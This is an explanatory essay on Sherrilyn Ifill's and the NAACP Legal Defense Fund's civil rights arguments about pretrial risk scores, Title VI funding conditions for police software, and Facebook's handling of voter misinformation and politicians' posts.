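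The court could equalize the two groups' false alarm rates by labelling only about 179 people in group A high risk, so that only 14% of those never rearrested would carry the label. But about 571 people with a 60% chance of rearrest would then be labelled low risk, raising the average chance of rearrest in group A's low-risk category to 48%. In group B, "low risk" would still mean a 20% chance, so a judge would have to know the defendant's group to interpret the label. Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable unless the groups have equal rearrest rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

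COMPAS, a commercial risk score, was the subject of a well-known dispute. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that among people in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups, and both claims could be true. The LDF cited ProPublica's article in its New York testimony, and StateScoop reported that the article had helped inspire the law that created the task force.

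Dixon's objection is more fundamental, because both tests count arrests rather than crimes. Suppose 60% of each group commits a new offence. If police arrest five in six of the offenders in group A and half of those in group B, the rearrest rates will be 50% and 30%. The tool will rate group A as riskier even though both groups reoffend at the same rate, and neither test would show why.

### Whether judges do better on their own

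The usual reply to criticism of risk scores is that judges treated defendants unequally before they had them. In the *Joint Statement Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), associations of public defenders and other lawyers wrote that courts had historically detained African Americans at five times the rate of white people and set higher bail for them. The associations worried that the tools would not correct this, although they had endorsed validated ones in 2017. The signatories of the National Association for Public Defense's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* relied on the principle that most defendants should be free before trial.

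The strongest evidence for the tools comes from New York City. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used records of past cases to simulate what would have happened if an algorithm had made every release decision. They estimated that it could have cut jailing by up to 42% with no increase in missed court dates, and that it could have made such gains while reducing racial disparities.

Judges can ignore a risk score, and the tools' supporters present this as a safeguard. In its reply to the coalition, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which developed a widely used tool, stressed that scores inform judges and don't replace them. It said that early research showed benefits, but it gave no figures. Judges' discretion also reduces those benefits. When Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores, Megan Stevenson found only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned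 to their old habits.

Twenty-seven researchers signed the statement described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019). They argued that many pretrial risk assessment tools define flight and danger too broadly, and that none could adequately tell one person's risk of violence from another's.

In 2018, the Brooklyn Community Bail Fund, a charity that pays bail for people who cannot afford it, reported that New York's tool had rated 88% of the fund's clients as moderate or high flight risks, yet 95% of clients made all their court dates. This is limited evidence against the tool, because the fund may have chosen reliable clients or helped them get to court. But it does show that a risk label can mislead a judge who does not know what percentage it stands for.

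On this evidence, a good risk score could probably improve on the decisions of unaided judges, but the result depends on how courts use it. The LDF had a reasonable case for refusing to treat scores as a substitute for bail reform. Its case is weaker where the alternative to a score is a judge deciding alone under the old system.

### Ifill's remedy: federal money

Ifill's own proposal concerned police departments as a whole. Testifying in June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis officer killed George Floyd, she urged the House Judiciary Committee to strengthen a police reform bill. She wanted the bill to ban transfers of military equipment to police and to extend its abolition of qualified immunity, which shields officers from many lawsuits, to pending cases. She also called for "an immediate review" under Title VI of all federal grants to police departments, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund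 reported. She argued that departments should lose their grants if they hired officers whom other forces had fired for misconduct, or if they had suspicious numbers of deaths in custody.

In April 2021 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF) asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to suspend police grants until the Justice Department could confirm that recipients were obeying Title VI. The letter came days after a jury convicted Floyd's killer, and NPR (2021) reported that Ifill considered Title VI potentially more powerful than the investigation Garland had just opened in Minneapolis. That investigation covered one department, whereas a condition on grants would apply to every department that took the money. In the LDF's announcement, Ifill said Title VI "has never been vigorously enforced against law enforcement agencies". As in New York, the LDF put the burden of proof on the police, who would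 have to show that their enforcement did not discriminate, "including that it does not have a disparate impact on communities of color".

She had good reason to appeal to the attorney general instead of a court. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. Agency regulations also prohibited unjustified unequal effects, but only the federal government could enforce them. Residents who thought patrol software unfairly burdened Black neighbourhoods could file a complaint with the Justice Department, but they could not sue under those regulations themselves.

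Title VI also limits the government's power to cut off funding. An agency must first seek voluntary compliance, offer a hearing and make a formal finding, and it can cut funds only to the program at fault. Suspending all police grants before any finding would have been hard to defend in court. In September 2021 the Justice Department began reviewing how it enforced Title VI against the agencies it funds, but it did not suspend their grants during the review.

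### From grants to software

Ifill does not appear to have applied this remedy to algorithms, and the LDF's announcement of the 2021 letter does not mention software. Extending the remedy to them is an inference, but a small one. If a police department buys a forecasting program with a federal grant, its patrols are still the kind of "enforcement activity" that the LDF wanted departments to justify. The Justice Department could ask for stops and arrests by race in the places the program selected, and for evidence that the patrols reduced crime. It could also ask whether a version that used burglary reports and left out drug arrests would work as well and produce less unequal results. Democrats in Congress, led by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, made a similar argument in January 2024, when they urged the department to stop funding predictive policing until it could ensure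 that recipients complied with Title VI.

LDF staff had earlier supported a similar approach at city level. In August 2018, LDF lawyer Marne Lenox signed a coalition letter to the New York task force, which the AI Now Institute's compilation reprints. The signatories suggested that the city make some agency funding depend on outside audits of algorithms. They also proposed a version of the four-fifths benchmark. An agency whose software had a large unequal effect would have to stop using it unless the agency publicly explained why it needed the system and showed that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The benchmark was loosely worded as a rate that "varies by four-fifths or more", which, taken literally, would cover only very large gaps.

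### The federal retreat since 2025

The Title VI remedy depends on a federal government that wants to use it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to abandon disparate impact as far as the law allowed. That December the Justice Department removed the ban on unintended discriminatory effects from its Title VI regulations. The statute still forbids intentional discrimination, but the disparate impact part of the LDF's request relied on the rule the department removed.

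The federal government has also threatened to withhold money in pursuit of goals the LDF opposes. In April 2025 the Education Department told states that schools could lose federal funds unless they certified compliance with its own reading of Title VI. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *LDF Reaffirms Schools’ Legal Right to Provide Equal Access and Opportunity* (2025) called that reading incorrect. The same week, in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Leadership Conference and Civil Rights Groups Letter to the Civil Rights Division* (2025), more than 70 organisations complained to the Justice Department that its Civil Rights Division was undermining the laws it enforces. Ifill had made the same charge in September 2020, so she knew how much the remedy depended on who held office.

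Other laws and proposals address discriminatory effects. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and a president cannot repeal that by executive order. Illinois lets residents sue state and local governments over discriminatory effects, which could cover police software. In December 2025 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Clarke reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would bar algorithms used in important decisions from having discriminatory effects and require independent audits before and after their release. It would also let individuals sue, so enforcement would not depend on the attorney general.

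### The objection about racial balancing

Trump's order rested on the old objection that liability for unequal results pushes institutions to balance their numbers by race. This happened in New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones and the city feared a lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had itself discriminated by race.

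Defenders of disparate impact answer that the law does not require equal results, because a justified practice remains legal if there is no fairer alternative. The Supreme Court stressed these limits in 2015, when it upheld disparate impact claims in housing and warned courts against imposing quotas.

With software, the objection is much stronger against some remedies than others. To equalise false alarms in the example above, a court would have to label people with the same chance of rearrest differently because of their group, which is close to what the critics fear. But removing drug arrests from a patrol forecast changes the inputs for every neighbourhood in the same way, so a department sets no quota for anyone if it makes this change and finds that the program predicts burglary just as well.

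## Facebook, free speech and democracy

Ifill left police software mostly to her staff but challenged Facebook herself. In a speech at Georgetown University on 17 October 2019, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the civil rights movement to defend the company's policy on politicians' speech. Ifill replied with an op-ed in the Washington Post.

Facebook used outside fact-checkers to rate posts and showed posts rated false to fewer people. In September 2019 it confirmed that politicians were exempt. It also presumed that politicians' posts were newsworthy and would leave them up, even if they broke other rules, unless the likely harm outweighed the public's interest in seeing them. In early October it dropped a rule against ads with "false or misleading content", as Ross reported in *Civil rights leaders rebuke Zuckerberg's free speech address* (2019).

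### Zuckerberg's case

In Facebook's *Mark Zuckerberg Stands for Voice and Free Expression* (2019), Zuckerberg argued that giving more people a voice had always helped the powerless. He quoted the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who called free expression "the great moral renovator of society". He also quoted a civil rights leader as saying that nearly all the movement's cases depended on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Zuckerberg said that people want to restrict speech in tense times, and that the restrictions often hurt minority views.

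He thought that voters should judge politicians' claims for themselves, and that a private company should not censor candidates. He had considered banning all political ads, but he thought a ban would favour incumbents and whoever the media chose to cover. He also saw no clear line between an ad for a candidate and an ad about healthcare or immigration. To fight misinformation, he preferred to check who was speaking. He said that much of what Russian accounts posted around the 2016 election would have been acceptable from Americans, and that the accounts' main offence was using false identities.

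Zuckerberg also conceded that the First Amendment does not apply to companies, and that a strict version of it would force Facebook to carry terrorist propaganda. He told the students that "voting is voice" and that even politicians could not use Facebook for voter suppression, which means rules, threats or false information that keep eligible people from voting.

### Ifill's reply

Ifill called the speech a "profound misreading of the civil rights movement in America". She wrote that the movement "was not fought to vindicate free speech rights under the First Amendment", but to secure the "full citizenship and human dignity" that the Fourteenth Amendment had promised Black people.

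Voting is part of that citizenship, and false information can keep people from doing it. In Philadelphia in 2008, flyers near a university warned that police would be at the polls looking for people with unpaid parking tickets. Anyone who believed this and stayed home lost a vote, and a later correction could not restore it. Ifill also blamed Facebook for damage in the 2016 election, when Russian accounts posing as Americans posted about Black Lives Matter and police misconduct.

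Ifill concluded that a platform that exempts politicians from its rules on false speech cannot claim the movement's support, because politicians had done much of the suppression. Bernice King, Martin Luther King's daughter, made a similar point the same day, writing that politicians' disinformation campaigns had created the atmosphere for her father's assassination.

The word "exempts" is the weak point, because Zuckerberg had said that the ban on voter suppression covered politicians too. Facebook had therefore already accepted part of Ifill's argument in its stated policy. Ifill and Zuckerberg still disagreed about lies on other subjects, and about whether Facebook would enforce the ban against someone powerful.

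### The First Amendment and the movement

Randolph May, who heads a free-market think tank, replied to Ifill in *Free speech and civil rights are inextricably intertwined* (Washington Examiner, 2019). He argued that the First Amendment had protected the civil rights movement when it was most vulnerable. In *NAACP v. Patterson* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership lists. In *NAACP v. Button* (1963), it struck down Virginia's restrictions on how the NAACP found clients for desegregation lawsuits. Without such rulings, May wrote, the movement might have been set back by decades.

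May is right about the history, and *Button* protected the kind of litigation that the LDF depends on. But in both cases a state government was trying to cripple the NAACP, as a reply to May in Blavity pointed out. Neither ruling governs what a private company publishes. Facebook could have refused every false political ad without violating the First Amendment. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes government regulation of social media, likewise says that the amendment does not generally bind private companies.

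That answer also limits Ifill's argument, because the Fourteenth Amendment, too, restrains governments and not private companies. Facebook does not violate equal protection by running a false ad. Both writers are asking the company to adopt the values behind an amendment that does not bind it. Gans (2020), in *Speech and Its Relationship to Equality*, argued that platforms should weigh both sets of values. Google partly funded the research behind that brief.

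The First and Fourteenth Amendments are also harder to separate than they appear in the exchange. The First Amendment mentions only Congress. When the NAACP won its free speech cases against Alabama and Virginia, the Supreme Court applied First Amendment protections to those states through the Fourteenth, the amendment Ifill was defending.

Quillette's *Mark Zuckerberg and the Changing Civil Rights Movement* (2019), which mistakenly called Ifill the president of the NAACP, raised a different objection. It accepted her description of the movement's goal but argued that King and others also believed in free speech as an ideal, because they expected truth to win a fair contest of ideas. Ifill could agree and still answer that the date of an election is not an idea to debate. The Supreme Court left room for this distinction in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), where it said it did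 not doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

Private speakers can also be liable for such messages. In 2023 a federal judge ruled against two activists who had claimed in robocalls to Black voters that voting by mail would help police trace old warrants. The judge relied partly on the Voting Rights Act, whose ban on intimidating voters covers private people. The ruling supports Ifill's claim that false information can be used to attack the right to vote, but it does not make a platform liable for what politicians post.

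### Who decides what is false

Ifill wanted Facebook to remove more content, which leaves open who would decide what is false. Some claims can be checked against the public record, such as when the polls close or who must register. Others are harder to judge, such as a report that a polling station has closed, which can keep people at home if it is false but send them to the right place if it is true.

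In June 2020 Facebook promised to check such reports with state election officials, including in the 72 hours before election day. Murphy and Cacace (2020), the company's outside reviewers, welcomed this in *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* but warned that some state officials had themselves taken part in voter suppression or given out wrong information. They wanted Facebook to also consult non-partisan election monitors and reliable news reports.

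Even a careful reviewer would make many mistakes, because most political posts are not lies about voting. Suppose 1 million posts include 1,000 that break the rule, and the reviewer judges 99% of each kind correctly:

1,000 false posts × 99% = 990 rightly removed

999,000 legitimate posts × 1% = 9,990 wrongly removed

Ten out of eleven removals would be mistakes. Facebook had a similar problem in the 2018 midterms, when most posts that users reported as incorrect voting information were political opinions they disagreed with. In response, the company stopped sending most such reports to human reviewers. An appeal required a formal decision, so users could not appeal when their reports went unreviewed. The independent Oversight Board, which Zuckerberg had presented at Georgetown as a check on the company's power, could not hear those complaints from users.

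Moderation mistakes could harm the people Ifill wanted to protect. Gans noted that platforms had repeatedly used rules against hateful speech to silence women who challenged sexism and people of colour who challenged police abuse. He suggested that companies label fabricated news and stop recommending hateful posts, instead of always deleting them. Mistakes would then do less harm, but a label does little to help a voter who has already missed a deadline because of false information.

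Political bias is hard to measure. If Facebook removed more posts from one party, the cause could be biased reviewers or more falsehoods from that party. Ifill's position is therefore strongest for a narrow rule covering facts about how to vote, and much weaker for a general duty to police politicians' honesty.

### Trump's posts in May 2020

President Trump tested the narrow rule seven months after the speech. On 20 May 2020 he posted that Nevada was sending out "illegal" mail ballots and that Michigan had illegally sent absentee ballots to 7.7 million people. Michigan had sent applications for ballots, and he later corrected that word. On 26 May he wrote that California was sending ballots to "anyone living in the state, no matter who they are", although only registered voters would get one.

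Facebook's policy banned false statements about how to vote or register, but the company left all three posts up. It read the Nevada and Michigan posts as accusations that officials had broken the law, and its rules allowed such accusations. It treated the California post as loose wording, because people often say "anyone" when they mean registered voters.

The reasoning is more defensible for Michigan than for California. State courts did not uphold the Michigan mailing until later that year, so a reviewer in May would have had to predict their rulings. For California, the reviewer only needed to look up who received a ballot. Murphy and Cacace thought all of the posts broke the policy, and Facebook's own voting rights consultant agreed. Civil rights leaders argued that voters may hesitate to use an official ballot if their president calls it illegal.

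On 29 May, during the protests over George Floyd's killing, Trump wrote that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter covered the message with a warning that it glorified violence, but users could still click through to read it. Zuckerberg left it untouched on Facebook. He said that he had a "visceral negative reaction" to the rhetoric but that people needed to know whether the government was planning to use force, according to TheWrap's *‘Stunned’ Civil Rights Activists Rip Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook Over Trump Treatment*.

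That is a serious reason to let people read a president's threat, but it does not explain why Facebook added no warning. Twitter added one, and its users could still read the threat.

### Two calls with Facebook

On the evening of 1 June, Ifill joined a video call with Zuckerberg, his deputy Sheryl Sandberg and other executives. Vanita Gupta, the head of the Leadership Conference, and Rashad Robinson, the head of the racial justice group Color of Change, joined her. That day, Facebook employees had staged a virtual walkout over the posts.

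In a joint statement afterwards, quoted in Axios' *Civil rights leaders blast Facebook after meeting with Zuckerberg*, the three leaders said Zuckerberg had given "incomprehensible explanations" for leaving the posts up. They wrote that he "did not demonstrate understanding of historic or modern-day voter suppression" and refused to acknowledge that Facebook was facilitating a call for violence against protesters. Facebook replied that it was grateful for their "candid, honest feedback" but did not address their claims.

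Over the next few weeks the company announced a page of official voting information and said it would remove false claims that immigration agents would be at polling places. It would also label posts that broke its rules but that it left up because they were newsworthy. A second label, linking to the voting information, would go on posts about voting, whether they were true or false. Murphy and Cacace feared that users would soon ignore this second label.

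Gupta and Ifill had another call with Facebook's leadership on 7 July. In a joint statement, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Readout of Civil Rights Leaders Call with Facebook* (2020), they called the recent announcements "incremental" and asked for bolder action on voter disinformation and hate speech. Zuckerberg and Sandberg met separately that day with the leaders of an advertising boycott, including Robinson and Derrick Johnson of the NAACP. Accounts of that meeting are not evidence of what Ifill said.

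### The civil rights audit

On 8 July, Facebook published the final report of its civil rights audit, an outside review of how its products and policies affect the rights of protected groups. Laura Murphy, a civil liberties advocate, had led the audit since 2018 with Megan Cacace, a civil rights lawyer, and they had consulted more than 100 organisations.

Murphy and Cacace credited Facebook with progress. It had banned threats that voters would face arrest or deportation, and ads describing voting as pointless. Between March and May 2020 it removed more than 100,000 items in the United States for voter interference. But they called its decisions on Trump's posts a "tremendous setback", and said they had been unable to speak to the decision-makers until it was too late.

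They also questioned a statistic that Facebook used to show how well its software worked. Of the voter suppression posts that Facebook removed in 2018, the software had found over 90% before any user reported them. But that rate leaves out the posts that nobody found. If 1,000 posts break the rule, and software finds 90 and users find 10, the company can report a rate of 90% while 900 posts stay up.

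Facebook had also begun to test its algorithms for bias. One tool, Fairness Flow, compared a program's accuracy across groups and flagged gaps in the training data. Facebook's engineers had found that a video-calling camera followed people of some skin tones and genders less well than others, and they improved it with more varied test data. During India's 2019 election, the company used Fairness Flow to check whether a program that picked out political posts for human review worked equally well across languages and regions.

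These checks were voluntary, and Facebook had used them only a few times. Murphy and Cacace had too little access to say whether the checks worked, and wanted them to be mandatory for every team. They acknowledged that a company cannot compare results by race unless it collects or estimates its users' race, and that doing so raises privacy concerns.

### What Facebook changed and what Meta does now

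The Leadership Conference, the LDF and ten other organisations responded to the audit in the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Facebook’s Civil Rights Audit Shows Need for Reforms* (2020), which does not carry Ifill's name. They demanded that Facebook build up its civil rights expertise, apply its voting rules consistently, end "loopholes for politicians" and tackle algorithmic bias.

Facebook met some of these demands. In September 2020 it extended its voting rules to implied falsehoods, giving the example of a claim that anybody with a driving licence would get a ballot. Trump had made a similar claim in writing about California. In January 2021 Facebook appointed Roy Austin, a former Justice Department official, as its first vice president for civil rights. In June 2021 it stopped presuming that politicians' posts were newsworthy but kept their exemption from fact-checking.

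The clearest change on algorithms came from a government lawsuit. In 2022 Meta, formerly Facebook, settled a case over housing ads in which the Justice Department alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Meta agreed to compare the people eligible to see a housing ad with those who actually saw it, by sex and estimated race, and to reduce the differences. It found a way to estimate race for this purpose after the government required it to reduce those differences.

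In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and Zuckerberg said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. A critic argued in The Bulwark's *Zuckerberg vs. Democracy* that Zuckerberg had given in to pressure from Trump in the hope of getting help against foreign regulators. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech.

In the US, Meta replaced fact-checking with Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections. Meta publishes a note only if people who have usually disagreed in the past rate it helpful. This partly addresses the problem of political bias, because neither side can publish a correction alone. But agreement takes time, and it is least likely on the most partisan claims. Politicians' posts can receive notes, but ads cannot. Meta kept its separate ban on false information about when, where and how to vote.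 If Meta enforces it, that ban covers the lies that worried Ifill most.

### Ifill on AI since 2022

Ifill has said little about AI in her prominent public work since she left the LDF. The five issues of *Sherrilyn’s Newsletter* from early 2026 that appear on Reletter cover immigration enforcement, resistance to the Trump administration, Martin Luther King Day and the SAVE Act, which would require proof of citizenship. She called the act a "voter suppression bill".

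In April 2026, Ifill discussed uneven "neutrality" in the media and America's obsession with wealth, according to the description of *Sherrilyn Ifill on Rebuilding Post-Trump* (2026), an episode of The Best People with Nicolle Wallace. Those subjects are close to the political power of technology owners, but the description mentions neither technology owners nor AI. She may well have commented on AI, synthetic media or online disinformation in other interviews or posts. She does not appear to have taken a public position on the risk that advanced AI could cause mass deaths or escape human control.
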